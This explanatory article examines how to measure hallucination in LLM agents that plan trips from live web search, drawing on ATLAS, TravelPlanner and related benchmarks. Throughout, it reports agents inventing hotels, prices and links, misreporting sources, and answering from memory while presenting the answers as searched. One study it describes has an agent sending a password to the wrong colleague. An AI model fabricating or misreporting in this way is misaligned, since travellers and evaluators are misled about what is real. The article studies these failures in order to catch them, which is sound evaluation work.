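# Measuring hallucination in AI agents that plan from live web search

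## What changes when an agent plans from the live web

An AI travel planner takes a request in ordinary language, such as three days in Charlotte for one person on a fixed budget, and writes an itinerary with flights, a hotel, restaurants and sights. The large language model that writes it works by continuing text plausibly, and a hotel that does not exist can look as plausible as one that does. Researchers call a detail a hallucination if the plan states it as fact but it is false or has no support in the planner's sources. Hallucinations are fairly easy to count when the planner draws on a closed database, because anything outside the database is wrong by definition. Counting them is much harder when the planner searches the open web, because nobody has a list of everything that exists.

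In September 2025 the BBC reported that two tourists in Peru had shown a local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a screenshot of their plan to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* retells the guide's account, in which he says the name combines two places unrelated to the description. The pair had already spent nearly $160 on a ride to a rural road, without a guide.

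It is unclear which chatbot wrote the plan. Mugglehead's *Getting AI bots to plan your next trip could be dangerous* calls it unspecified, while the OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary, refers loosely to tools like ChatGPT. Reports of this kind also rarely specify whether the chatbot searched the web before answering, which matters for measurement. A model working from memory may have combined two Andean place names. A model that had searched may have copied the canyon from a page written by another model. Skift's *Welcome to the Age of Travel Slop* describes an internet full of AI-generated trip planning, with inaccurate details and nonexistent destinations. Either error would have cost the tourists the same $160, but different checks would have caught each one.

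Many errors in AI travel plans are wrong details about real places, which get less news coverage than invented canyons. Chris Dyer, an AI expert who planned a family holiday in Japan with several models, told Elliott Confidential about a wrong ferry time, a temple under renovation and a restaurant that had switched to reservations only (*Why the brave new world of AI travel planning is already broken*). The plan misdescribed all of these, though some of the descriptions may well have been correct when first posted online.

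An *LLM agent* is a large language model that works in steps and can look things up, unlike a chatbot that only writes text. At any step it may issue a *tool call*, a short structured command that ordinary software executes. For example, a call might name two cities and a date. The software returns the flights, and the model reads them and decides what to request next. Designers often split the work between a *search agent*, which makes the calls and turns the results into structured records (name, city, price, times), and a *planner*, which composes the day-by-day plan from those records. For checking, the finished plan is treated as a list of *items*, such as a specific hotel in a specific city or a flight at a specific hour.

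### Faithful to the page, true in the world

*Faithfulness* is an item's agreement with the material the agent retrieved, and *factual accuracy* is its agreement with the world. In a live-search system, an item can have either one without the other, though people tend to conflate them. Suppose a plan puts Monday's dinner at a certain restaurant in Baltimore.

| | The restaurant serves dinner on Mondays | The restaurant is closed on Mondays |
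|---|---|---|
| A retrieved page lists Monday dinner | Faithful and true | Faithful to a wrong page, perhaps one that nobody has updated since the hours changed |
| No retrieved page gives the opening hours | True but unsupported: the model filled in the hours and happened to be right | Neither faithful nor true |

Someone who has only the retrieved pages can catch everything in the bottom row but can't tell when a page is wrong. Phoning the restaurant catches everything in the right-hand column but misses the lucky guess. The traveller still gets dinner after a lucky guess, but an agent that guesses opening hours will guess wrong on some other night, so a person deciding whether to deploy it would want to know that it guesses.

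The Sacred Canyon of Humantay belongs somewhere in the right-hand column. Without the chatbot's search log nobody can say in which row.

### In a sandbox the check is a lookup

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by using a *sandbox*, a closed, fixed database that stands in for the world, so the testers know every true answer in advance. Most later work on travel agents uses this benchmark or responds to it. Its six search tools give access to nearly four million records, but 99 percent of them are flights, all from a single month in spring 2022. The database has just under 20,000 places that a plan can include: 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 lodgings.

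The benchmark has 1,225 requests, split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The training requests come with human-written plans. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one to three cities. Twenty graduate students wrote plans for the requests, and the researchers accepted only plans that met every constraint in the evaluation script, so each request has at least one workable answer.

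The relevant constraint is that every detail in the plan must come from within the sandbox; anything else counts as a hallucination. To check this, GPT-4-Turbo extracts the items from the agent's prose into a fixed format, and a script then evaluates them against the database. The lookup takes almost no compute and will give the same yes or no next year. The extraction step uses a language model, which could in principle garble a name, but the model isn't used to decide whether a hotel exists.

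A detail can pass the lookup and still be false in the world. Xie and colleagues took restaurant names from a Zomato dataset and lodgings from an Airbnb one, then assigned both to cities at random. They made up the air fares by multiplying the distance by a random factor. The sample plan in their prompt puts the traveller up in an "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!" in Charlotte, North Carolina, although Bushwick is in Brooklyn. An item like that passes if the database holds it, and a real hotel in Charlotte that the database lacks would fail. The reshuffling is deliberate, since it keeps a model from scoring points with what it remembers about the actual Charlotte. Inside the sandbox, the database alone determines what counts as true, so the right-hand column of the table above shrinks to whatever the database does not contain.

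Agents did poorly even in this small world, where the tools return exactly what is in it. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the original study, passed the within-sandbox rule on only 31 to 37 percent of test requests, depending on difficulty, when it had to gather the information itself. Too little searching explains a good part of this. On seven-day trips the agent recorded fewer than one flight search on average, while the reference plans needed four, and an agent that hasn't found a flight either leaves a gap or invents one. When Xie and colleagues fixed the destination cities and put the necessary information in the prompt, the pass rate rose to between 72 and 79 percent, so more than a fifth of the model's plans still included something from outside the database.

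Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TripTailor*, ran a similar check using a database of real places in 40 Chinese cities, with 89,224 hotels and 422,120 restaurants. They too supplied search results in advance, so the errors they counted arose in planning. Over 703 test requests, 96.6 percent of GPT-4o's plans stayed within the database, against 78.0 percent for o1-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. But o1-mini did better when two language models compared each generated plan with a real itinerary for the same request. They preferred o1-mini's plan to the real one 23.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's 12.9 percent of the time. An overall quality rating is evidently a poor substitute for a hallucination check.

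The number of worked examples in the prompt can also affect how often a model hallucinates. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the TravelPlanner requests with the reference information in the prompt, and varied the number of worked examples, each a request with a finished plan. They counted a plan as hallucinated if it named anything absent from the reference information. On the test set, with that information trimmed to what the request called for, the rate was 49.8 percent with no examples, 40.8 percent with one, 44.3 percent with two, 50.8 percent with four and 53.1 percent with five. The first example lowered the rate and further examples raised it, so the study only partly supports the claim, for which it is sometimes cited, that more examples make hallucination worse.

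Trimming the reference information reduced hallucination more than adding any number of examples. The trimming removed around 60 percent of a text that averaged 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the hallucination rate with one example in the prompt fell from 59.4 to 40.8 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that long prompts spread the model's attention too thin. The trimming result fits that explanation, but they did not test it directly.

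These models are all old now, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were already dated when o1-mini came out in 2024. The percentages should not be applied to a system from late 2026, but a planner can still make the same kind of error, writing down something different from the correct record in its prompt.

### Taking the sandbox away

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a September paper from Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, kept the requests from TravelPlanner's validation set but replaced the database tools with live Google Search. It compared three systems. The paper's own system, also called ATLAS, divides the work among several agents. One searches, one plans, one lists the constraints, one checks plans and sends faulty ones back for revision, and one orders new searches when the records found so far allow no valid plan. The second system, ReAct, is an older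 and simpler pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. The study treats it as ATLAS without the revisions and repeat searches. The third is a single agent that does everything itself. To compare the systems' truthfulness, the study introduced a *no-hallucination rate*, roughly the share of attempted plans in which a *judge*, a separate language model with its own search tool, can verify every item.

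Checking plans made from the live web requires a judge because the script used in the sandbox depended on a complete list of true answers, which the web is not. A restaurant that the script cannot find in the sandbox is false, but one that a web search cannot find may be false, may have opened last month, or may have its only page in another alphabet. Finding a name on the web is also weaker evidence than finding it in the sandbox. The name of the Humantay canyon now appears on many web pages, including news stories about its not existing, and a careless judge could count those as evidence for it.

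TravelPlanner's sandbox lists room types and house rules, such as "no parties", for its lodgings, so a script can check a plan against them. Choi and colleagues dropped both from the live version because ordinary search does not usually turn them up. The live test therefore checks fewer lodging requirements than the sandbox test does for the same requests, and scores from the two are not directly comparable.

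On the live web, the data also change over time. TravelPlanner always uses flights from spring 2022, because Xie and colleagues froze the database so that every agent would see the same information. Choi and colleagues ran their live experiment between 4 and 18 August 2025 and had to move all the trips into a one-month window from that time so that there would be flights and rooms to find. A fare that the search agent read correctly can change before the judge looks it up. No one can repeat the experiment on the same web, so if another system scores higher a year later, some of the difference may be due to when it was tested rather than to the system itself.

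Live data makes agents hard enough to evaluate that one benchmark avoids it. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduces *TravelBench*, which takes its requests and user preferences from real use and gives agents ten real travel tools. But it returns stored results when agents call those tools, to keep the calls stable and let others reproduce the evaluation.

Live search also removes a tool whose output the planner can trust. A database query returns the row that the database holds, but the search agent in a live system is itself a language model. It reads the search results and writes the records, and it can write a record that no page supports. Choi and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a new score. If the search agent makes up a hotel and the planner copies the name and price correctly, the plan matches the records. Comparing the two, which would have exposed any invention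 in the sandbox, then finds nothing wrong. A search agent that reports every page correctly will still pass on any falsehoods the pages contain, including the machine-written ones that Skift complains about.

However, the live web also offers far more options, which should make it easier to find a valid plan. TravelPlanner has about sixteen lodgings per city on average, before minimum stays and house rules rule some out, and Xie and colleagues reset each request's budget based on the cost of the human-written plan. An agent may therefore have to find the one combination that works. On the web, if one hotel is too expensive, the agent can choose another nearby. Choi and colleagues found that all three systems easily fixed faults such as a repeated restaurant once they could search live. The researchers suggest that the larger number of options also explains why ReAct started out nearly level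 with ATLAS in the live setting.

That last suggestion is a guess, and the study's results only partly support it. If valid plans had become much easier to find, first attempts should have succeeded more often. But the share of ATLAS's first plans that met every constraint was 26.1 percent with live search and 44.4 percent in the sandbox, while ReAct's share was nearly the same in both settings (21.1 and 20.6 percent), even with the room constraints removed. Perhaps the extra options and the messier data roughly cancelled out for ReAct but not for ATLAS; the study does not separate the two effects. A wider choice of hotels helps an agent stay within a budget, but it does not ensure that the chosen hotel exists, and every additional search gives the search agent another chance to record a hotel that does not.

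## Where false details enter, from search query to finished plan

The appendix to the ATLAS study includes a live run in which the system was asked to plan a week in California for one person flying from Kona, Hawaii. ATLAS returned a plan with the first two nights at "Modern Homestay 2" in Los Angeles. In their feedback to the system, Choi and colleagues called this accommodation hallucinated, and the next plan replaced it with "Modern Hostel". The appendix has both plans but leaves out the search results and the records, so a reader cannot tell where Modern Homestay 2 came from. The model may have written the name from memory, found an Airbnb listing that no longer exists, garbled the name of a real one, or invented an entry to fill a table. Each of these errors happens at a different stage and leaves a different trace in a complete log.

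Choi and colleagues describe the stages in the notation of constraint satisfaction, which helps tell the errors apart. The search agent collects raw observations O, such as the text of search results, and extracts a set of records D from them. Each slot x in the plan, such as the bed for the first night, has a set of candidates D(x) drawn from those records. A plan σ fills the slot with a value σ(x), which must come from D(x).

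If σ(x) is not in D(x), the planner added it. If σ(x) is in D(x) but nothing in O supports it, the mistake happened during extraction. If O supports it and it is still false, the web page was wrong or described something else. ATLAS has a checking agent whose prompt calls it "very important" that every detail come from the provided information. The agent receives D but not O, so it can catch details the planner added but not those added during extraction.

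### Answering from memory

According to Choi and colleagues' failure analysis, the single agent in the live experiment had search available but consistently failed to use it, relying on the model's internal knowledge instead. If a plan names a San Diego hotel but the agent's log has no lodging search for that city, the name came from the model. A short script can count such cases, but it will also flag many true items, because a model can place the Griffith Observatory in Los Angeles without searching. A fare for next month does require a search, because no model can have learned it in training.

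An agent can guess an answer first and then search for confirmation, so a search in the log does not prove that the agent learned anything from it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates this with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions from OpenAI, each with one short answer. With no tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5 percent of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, so a good score on the benchmark partly measures what a model remembers.

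The researchers then gave six models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, after removing every document that supported a right answer. The models' average score fell from 26.1 percent without tools to 6.2 percent with this search tool. The study concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and the remaining documents probably did lead some models away from correct guesses. But the score counts only correct answers, so a model would also lose points if it found no support and declined to answer, as a travel-planning agent should.

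The study also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share passed 60 percent in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

An evaluator should be able to trace a hotel in the same way. If "Modern Homestay 2" appears in a query before it appears in any result, the agent guessed the name. The percentages may be different for travel, though. The ATLAS tools leave less room for guessing names, since their sample queries are general, such as a search for restaurants of a certain cuisine in a certain city. BrowseComp questions also have one obscure answer each, while a hotel request has many acceptable ones.

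To test how agents do when memory can't help, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, all eleven models tested scored below 2 percent. With search, they scored between 28.0 percent (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2 percent (GPT 5.4), compared with 51 to 77 percent on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since human searchers solved about the same share of both sets (31 and 30 percent). *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) found similar results with 800 questions on recent facts, with even the leading models scoring below 50 percent with web tools and below 11 percent without them. Room prices and flight times are also recent facts, though they are usually much easier to find than the answers to these questions.

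*Mr.LHDR* (2026) covers 25 systems on long research tasks that involve both images and text. A language model checked each run against a list of the intermediate conclusions the task required, and found 56.6 percent of those conclusions unsupported. One of the study's labels for these failures covers agents that found a plausible answer early and stopped looking, and another covers guesses and inventions. The 56.6 percent also includes other kinds of failure, so it is not a hallucination rate.

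### A page that is old, or about somewhere else

Many travel sites show a price only after the visitor has entered dates, and search engines do not index those prices. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tested ten search systems on 130 long web-research tasks. The answers to 57 of these tasks change over time, such as which rooms are free at a hotel on a given night. Most systems did worse on those 57 than on the rest. The human participants and OpenAI's Operator, which clicks through live websites in a browser, did about as well or better on them. The researchers suspect that agents without real-time browsing fall back on outdated or invented values.

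ATLAS's live tools restrict each search to a few sites: Google Flights and Expedia for flights, Expedia, Airbnb and Booking.com for lodging, and Tripadvisor for restaurants and attractions. That should keep out most machine-written travel blogs. But prices on several of these sites depend on the dates entered, and Choi and colleagues don't specify whether the tool opens the pages or reads only what the search engine returns. If it reads only what the search engine returns, the text may not include the price for a particular night.

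A page can also give accurate information about the wrong place. The instructions for the ATLAS tools require the agent to use city names exactly as given, and specify that "Washington" means "the one in Seattle, WA", not Washington, D.C. But in a demonstration of a trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, the system recorded a drive of 693 kilometres. That distance fits the capital, since a drive from Seattle would be several times as long. If the flight search had used Seattle and the driving search had used the capital, the plan would have mixed two cities on opposite coasts, although each record would still have matched its source.

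Retrieving a page that only nearly matches the task can lead to further errors. *Mind2Web 2* describes agents that did this and then added plausible details that the pages did not support.

When a web page contains a false detail, the log shows no error, because the agent recorded the page accurately and the plan matches that record. The page can mislead an evaluator as easily as it misled the agent. The evaluator may notice an old date or an address in another state, but otherwise only a second, independent source will reveal the error.

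### Filling the columns

The language model that writes ATLAS's live records receives the search results and a prompt with instructions for turning them into rows. Choi and colleagues published all four prompts.

| Search | Columns the model must return | Columns it may leave empty | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Flight number, price, departure, arrival, duration, date, both cities | None, but an airline code may replace the flight number | No minimum, cheapest first |
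| Lodging | Name, price, maximum occupancy, rating, city | Maximum occupancy and rating | No minimum, cheapest first |
| Attractions | Name, address, phone, website, city | None | At least 6, most popular first |
| Restaurants | Name, average cost, cuisines, rating, city | Rating | At least 10, and at least 4 of each cuisine requested |

The flight prompt includes the sentence "No field should be left blank or None", and the attraction prompt has a similar one. All four prompts also tell the model to return "no information" if it finds no option at all. That instruction covers a search that fails completely, but not one that partly succeeds. Suppose the results contain a flight's price and departure time but neither its arrival time nor its duration. The model can drop the flight, break the rule about blanks, or make up plausible values. Dropping the flight would be safest, but the prompt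 also tells the model to extract all the necessary flight information. A language model can easily make up an arrival time, and once it is in the table it looks the same as one from Expedia.

The wording of these demands suggests that they cause invented details, but Choi and colleagues did not test this. One test would be to run the same searches with a prompt that allows blanks.

A minimum number of entries could have a similar effect. The restaurant prompt sets a minimum of ten places, and a small town may not have ten on Tripadvisor. If the user wants Mediterranean food, the model should try to return four Mediterranean restaurants, which may lead it to relabel a pizzeria as Mediterranean. The wording is softer here ("try to return"), so a model can return fewer without violating the prompt. The attraction prompt also calls for "at least 6 restaurants", presumably left over from the restaurant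 prompt.

Some false precision comes directly from the instructions. If there is no direct price for a restaurant, the model "MUST" choose a specific number based on price descriptions, dollar signs and the city's cost of living, but the record does not mark that number as an estimate. Lodging prices have to be per person per night, while booking sites usually quote the price of a room. The record does not show whether the model divided the room price among the guests.

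The restaurant table in the Myrtle Beach demonstration lists ten restaurants, exactly the minimum. All ten have an average cost, and nine of those costs are multiples of five dollars. Three restaurants have no rating. The prompt permits blanks for ratings but not for costs, so one would expect this pattern if the model had estimated the missing costs. A single table proves little, though, and some of the prices may have been on the page. The model did correctly list four of the restaurants in North Myrtle Beach, a separate city, rather than relabelling them to fit the request.

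The driving cost in the same demonstration also looks calculated. The record lists $34 for 693 kilometres, which is five cents a kilometre, rounded down to the dollar. Drives in the study's sandbox examples cost the same per kilometre. The $34 probably never came from a web page, so a judge that searched the web for its source would be unlikely to find one.

The agent is allowed to give an airline code in place of a flight number. In the sample plan, both flights between Hawaii and California are listed only as "HA", the code for Hawaiian Airlines. Omitting the number is more honest than inventing one, but it makes the flight harder to check, because the judge has to find out whether any Hawaiian Airlines plane leaves Kona for Los Angeles at 15:19 instead of looking up a particular flight. In the revised plan, a late-evening flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco is also listed only as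 "HA". That is surprising for an airline known for its routes to Hawaii, although a shared code with a partner airline could explain it.

A model can also produce false records by copying the sample rows in its prompts. The flight prompt shows flights from Buffalo to Atlanta in March 2022. The lodging prompt lists "Sunny Cobble Hill" in Tucson, Arizona, although Cobble Hill is a neighbourhood in Brooklyn. Nothing in the published runs indicates that ATLAS copied any of these samples, and an evaluator can rule this out by searching the records for the sample values.

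There are practical reasons to require complete rows. Choi and colleagues kept the sandbox's table format, and a system cannot add up the cost of a trip if a price is missing. But a prompt can be stricter about invention. *Mind2Web 2* uses a language model to extract facts from the answers it grades, and the prompt tells that model not to "add, omit, or invent any information" and to return null for anything missing. The same wording might not work as well in a travel agent, because extracting facts from messy search results is harder than extracting them from a finished answer. A simple test would be to run both kinds of prompt on the same saved search results and count the fields that the results do not support.

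An evaluator can catch extraction errors in any system with the same comparison, but has to save the raw search results during the run. Exact matching will raise some false alarms, because a page may give 7:30 PM where the record has 19:30, or the system may have correctly calculated a flight's duration by subtraction. A price or hotel name that appears nowhere in the results is a more serious sign of error.

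### Records that lose their source

None of the four tables has a column for the page where the model found the information. The attraction table has a website column, but that is for the attraction's own site. After each search, the agent writes the results into a notebook under a short label, such as a flight's route and date. The planner receives only the notebook, which doesn't distinguish a hotel found on Booking.com from one the extraction model made up.

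The labels can also introduce errors. The flight table has a date column, but the lodging table has none. If the agent searches for rooms in Los Angeles for two different weeks, only the labels show which prices belong to which week, so a wrong label would assign correct prices to the wrong week.

One remedy is to have the model give a link for each fact. *Mind2Web 2* gave its systems that instruction and had human annotators label the errors in five systems' answers on 30 of the tasks. The answers often contained expired or made-up links, and claims often had no link. In other cases the link worked, but the page was irrelevant or the agent had misreported it, for instance by changing a price. Misreporting was especially common in ChatGPT Search and Perplexity Pro Search, which search only briefly before answering. These answers date from April to June 2025, and newer systems may do better.

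Some agents reported faulty links even after finding the right page. In a task about fellowships, Operator went to the correct page but reported a link that differed from the real one by a few words. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, an open-source system, made up an Amazon link without visiting Amazon.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim 78 percent of the time for OpenAI Deep Research, which searches at length and writes a report, and 94 percent of the time for Claude with search. The paper adds that existing benchmarks of this kind do not check whether the cited addresses exist. When a page is missing, the model may have invented the address or the page may have gone offline, and a log of visited addresses shows which. Having ordinary software attach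 the address and time to each record as results arrive is safer, because the model then never has to retype a link.

### What the planner adds

ReAct, the simpler system in the ATLAS comparison, searched and presented what it found, but it also put details in the itinerary that were not in its search results. Choi and colleagues report that explicit feedback did not effectively solve this problem. They attribute ATLAS's better grounding to its overall design. ReAct lacks both ATLAS's checking agent and its extra searches, so the failure analysis cannot separate their effects.

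In two of the study's sandbox examples, the planner added a return drive that was missing from the search agent's records. For a trip from Pittsburgh to Baltimore, the search agent had recorded the drive there but not the drive back. The checking agent rejected the added drive because it wasn't in the records, and the system then searched for flights in both directions. The same thing happened with a trip from Charlotte to Hilton Head, but this time the planner added the unrecorded drive again after the flight search. Its next draft had the group drive there and fly home, which would have left the car behind. Only the fourth draft passed.

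The return drives missing from the records were real, since the road from Pittsburgh to Baltimore can be driven in both directions. A judge that looked only for false statements would have accepted them, but checking the plan against the records flags them.

A planner can also combine entries, such as by giving one hotel the price of another. An evaluator who searches the records for the name and the price separately will find both, so the check has to match the whole item to a single record. Even the final formatting can change a name. In the Baltimore example, the planner chose "Contemporary Home Away from Home, Entire house", and the system dropped the last two words when it converted the plan into its output format. The shorter name is harmless here, but on the live web it could match a different listing.

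*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its action history, or what it currently observes. In one case, an agent in a simulated company had to send a new password to a colleague named Mark Johnson. It failed to open his chat window, assumed it had opened, and sent the password to Mike Chen, whose window was still open. In another, a colleague asked a question that the agent had no information to answer, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks". A travel planner is in a similar position when a user asks whether breakfast is included and the lodging table has no column for breakfast.

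These errors are hard to study because an agent may do something different on the next run. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved the agent's full context just before a likely error and had each model they tested choose the next action from there. A separate language model then judged whether the action was faithful to that context. They collected these situations from existing agent benchmarks and grouped them into six types, including impossible goals, ambiguous instructions and distracting pop-ups. They found that even the strongest models of the time hallucinated, and that the gap between open and closed models was smaller than expected.

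The method suits travel planning. An evaluator can freeze the notebook after the search, run the planner on it twenty times, and count the items that match no record. Because the records stay fixed, changes on the web don't affect the runs. But the test does not detect false records, because the planner is supposed to rely on the notebook.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gives an example of an agent adding details that fit its own plan. The researchers gave the agent a list of the possible actions on each live web page and counted any action outside the list as hallucinated. They classified 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions this way. Most often, the agent tried to use a Search, Explore or Find button that would have suited its strategy but was not on the page. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, so the percentage is a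 poor guide to current systems. A planner that needs a hotel under $100 might similarly add one that is not in its search results.

### What a revision brings in

Feedback lets the system remove a false detail, but each replacement may also be false. The second California plan has six items that were not in the first: Modern Hostel, three restaurants in Los Angeles, and two flights within California. Between the two plans, the agent that orders new searches requested only the two flights. The restaurants may well have been in the notebook already, since a single restaurant search should return at least ten. Modern Hostel may have been there too, or the planner may have made it up when told to replace Modern Homestay 2. The published run doesn't include the notebook, so it is impossible to tell.

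ATLAS responded to the feedback by adding two relevant rules to its list of constraints. One forbade "Modern Homestay 2" by name but didn't ensure that its replacement exists. The other required every item to come from the provided information, which should stop the planner from inventing a hotel but doesn't help if the search agent invented one earlier. ATLAS keeps its records between rounds of feedback and searches again only if it can't make a valid plan from them, so a false record that nobody has noticed stays available.

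Across the whole live test, ATLAS's plans became more accurate with feedback, so the replacements were better on average than the originals. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that errors passed on from earlier steps were relatively rare in six research agents. Fabrication varied more by product, with Grok fabricating the most and Perplexity the least. Those agents were answering research queries, though, and the finding about passed-on errors may not hold for a planner that reuses its notebook over several rounds.

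*AgentHallu* (2026) tested whether language models can find where an error began when given the whole log. GPT-5 was best at deciding whether a run contained a hallucination, with an F1 score of 70.2 percent (F1 combines the share of flagged runs that are faulty with the share of faulty runs that the model flags). Finding the responsible step was much harder. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 41.1 percent correct, while open-source models averaged 10.9 percent, about the level of random guessing. Comparing each stage's saved output with the previous stage's takes more work to set up, but most of the comparison doesn't require a language model's judgment.

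| Stage | Error | Visible sign in the log | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The agent answers from memory | No search of that kind for that city | Compare the list of searches with the items in the plan |
| Writing the query | The agent guesses a name and looks for confirmation | The name appears in a query before it appears in any result | Find the first appearance of each name |
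| Reading the page | The page is out of date, wrong or about another place | Often none; sometimes an old date or an address elsewhere | Consult a second, independent source |
| Extracting records | The model fills an empty field or adds an entry | A value in the record is missing from the search results | Compare each field with the saved results |
| Storing records | The source is lost, or the label is wrong | No page address; the label differs from the search | Have software attach the address, dates and time of retrieval |
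| Composing the plan | The planner adds an item or merges two records | No single record matches the whole item | Match each item to one record, with all its details |
| Revising the plan | A new false item replaces the old one | An item is new in this draft, with no new search behind it | Compare the drafts and repeat every check on the new items |

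## Defining the score: what counts as a plan without hallucination

A developer repairing an agent needs to know at which stage each false detail came in. Someone choosing between two agents mostly wants one number for each, and the no-hallucination rate supplies it:

no-hallucination rate = number of plans in which every item passes ÷ number of plans attempted

In symbols, suppose an agent receives N requests. Let dᵢ be 1 if it returns a plan for request i and 0 if it doesn't, and let vᵢⱼ be 1 if item j of that plan passes the check and 0 if it fails. The rate is then

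(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ Πⱼ vᵢⱼ

The product is 1 only if every item passes, so a plan with one false restaurant and thirty true items scores 0, the same as a plan with no true items.

All-or-nothing counts were common in travel planning before ATLAS. In TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues calculate both a "micro" pass rate (the share of all constraints passed) and a "macro" pass rate (the share of plans that pass all their constraints). Chen and colleagues' hallucination rate for sandbox plans is also all-or-nothing. Subtracting it from 100 percent and replacing the reference text with the web gives a measure close to the no-hallucination rate.

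The formula doesn't define "item" or "passes", so two evaluators can apply it to the same plans and get very different figures.

### Two wordings in one paper

Choi and colleagues presented ATLAS at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their paper describes the score in the main text and again in an appendix.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that count as clean | All information comes from the search results and is also factually accurate | All details come from search results that are not themselves hallucinated |
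| What the judge does | Confirms factual accuracy with its own search tool | Verifies whether each detail "exists on the web" |
| Denominator | Plans, with no mention of undelivered ones | Plans attempted |

The definitions are similar, but the appendix describes only one check, which is whether a detail exists on the web. An evaluator who applied that check literally would often disagree with one who applied the main text's definition.

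| Item in a plan | Faithful and accurate (main text) | Exists on the web (appendix check) |
|---|---|---|
| A real hotel that the model remembered and no search returned | Fails | Passes |
| A restaurant that closed last year, taken from a listing that is still online | Fails | Passes |
| A real flight with the departure time of another weekday | Fails | Passes if the judge looks only for the flight |
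| A flat whose host deleted the listing after the agent found it | Passes, if accuracy means accuracy at the time of planning | Fails |
| An invented hotel | Fails | Fails |

In ATLAS's example of a week in California, Choi and colleagues objected to two places in the first plan. They called the hotel, Modern Homestay 2, hallucinated, and a breakfast at Humble Bird in Los Angeles "invalid in the sandbox". The paper doesn't explain either phrase. The live test had no sandbox, so perhaps the evaluation script treated the search agent's records as its database and didn't find Humble Bird there. If so, and if Humble Bird is a real restaurant, a plan whose only fault was this breakfast would fail the main text's definition but pass the web check.

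An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by recording separately whether the saved search results support each item and whether the item is true. The main text's definition requires both.

### Which details to check

An ATLAS itinerary lists the city, transport, meals, sights and accommodation for each day. Each flight has a route and two times, but almost everything else has only a name and a city. A judge that reads only the plan therefore can't check prices, opening hours or whether a room is free.

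Names and cities are the easiest fields to check because they rarely change in the weeks after planning, and two evaluators should usually agree on them. Evaluators still need a rule for what counts as being in a city. The California plan lists a "Travelodge by Wyndham San Francisco Airport North" as being in San Francisco, but the airport is outside the city limits. A strict judge might fail the hotel, although few travellers would complain.

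Flight times change more often, but they belong in any version of the score because a wrong one can make the traveller miss the trip. Opening hours matter too, because a check of names and cities would pass a visit to a closed attraction. The California plan, for example, schedules Griffith Observatory for Monday, 8 September 2025, and many museums and similar sights close on Mondays. *TravelEval* (2026) measures fictitious attractions and violations of opening hours separately, which is sensible because the two errors need different fixes.

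Availability is the hardest field to score because someone may book the last room between the agent's search and the judge's. Unless the agent makes bookings itself, it is probably better to leave availability out of the score and say so.

Checking only whether places exist gives a result that stays valid for longer, but it misses mistakes about real places, such as the wrong ferry time and the temple under renovation in Chris Dyer's plan for Japan. *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark for travel plans built from web documents, suggests that such mistakes are common. It scores individual facts, and the best result was 68.6 percent. Qwen3-VL-235B searched a lot but scored only 45.57 percent, which the study attributes to trouble copying facts accurately from noisy pages.

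A workable rule is to pass an item if a traveller who followed the plan exactly would find what the item describes. A plan that schedules dinner at a restaurant on Monday implies that the restaurant is open then, so the judge should check this even if the plan gives no hours.

A plan can be free of hallucination and still not suit the traveller. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a plan hallucination-free if everything it names matches a record in their synthetic database, and they score other requirements separately. One of these is meeting needs the traveller hasn't stated, such as the facilities a disabled guest would require. The best model, GPT-5.6, met such needs on only 46.3 percent of the tasks that had them, but met each of the other requirements on at least 86.7 percent. *VeriTrip* describes hallucination-free plans that don't suit the traveller as "factually true but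 preferentially wrong". They should lower the final pass rate but not the no-hallucination rate.

### Prices that never reach the plan

ATLAS's itineraries contain no prices, but the traveller's budget is one of the constraints. The prices for a budget check have to come from somewhere else, most likely the search agent's records.

Suppose the six hotel nights in California cost $180 each but are recorded at $90. The trip costs $6,100 but adds up to $5,560, so the plan passes the check against the traveller's $5,800 budget. A judge that reads only the plan finds no false price because the plan doesn't show one. The invented price therefore raises the final pass rate without lowering the no-hallucination rate.

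Restaurant prices are especially vulnerable to hallucination because the ATLAS prompt requires the model to give a price even if it finds none. An evaluator should count every price in the budget sum as an item and compare it with the saved search results. Some tolerance is reasonable, perhaps ten percent for hotels and a broad price band for meals. If nobody checks the prices, the published budget results need a warning that the prices are unchecked.

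### Items that nobody can settle

Sometimes a judge cannot confirm or refute an item, because a search may find as little about a real guesthouse without a website as about an invented hotel.

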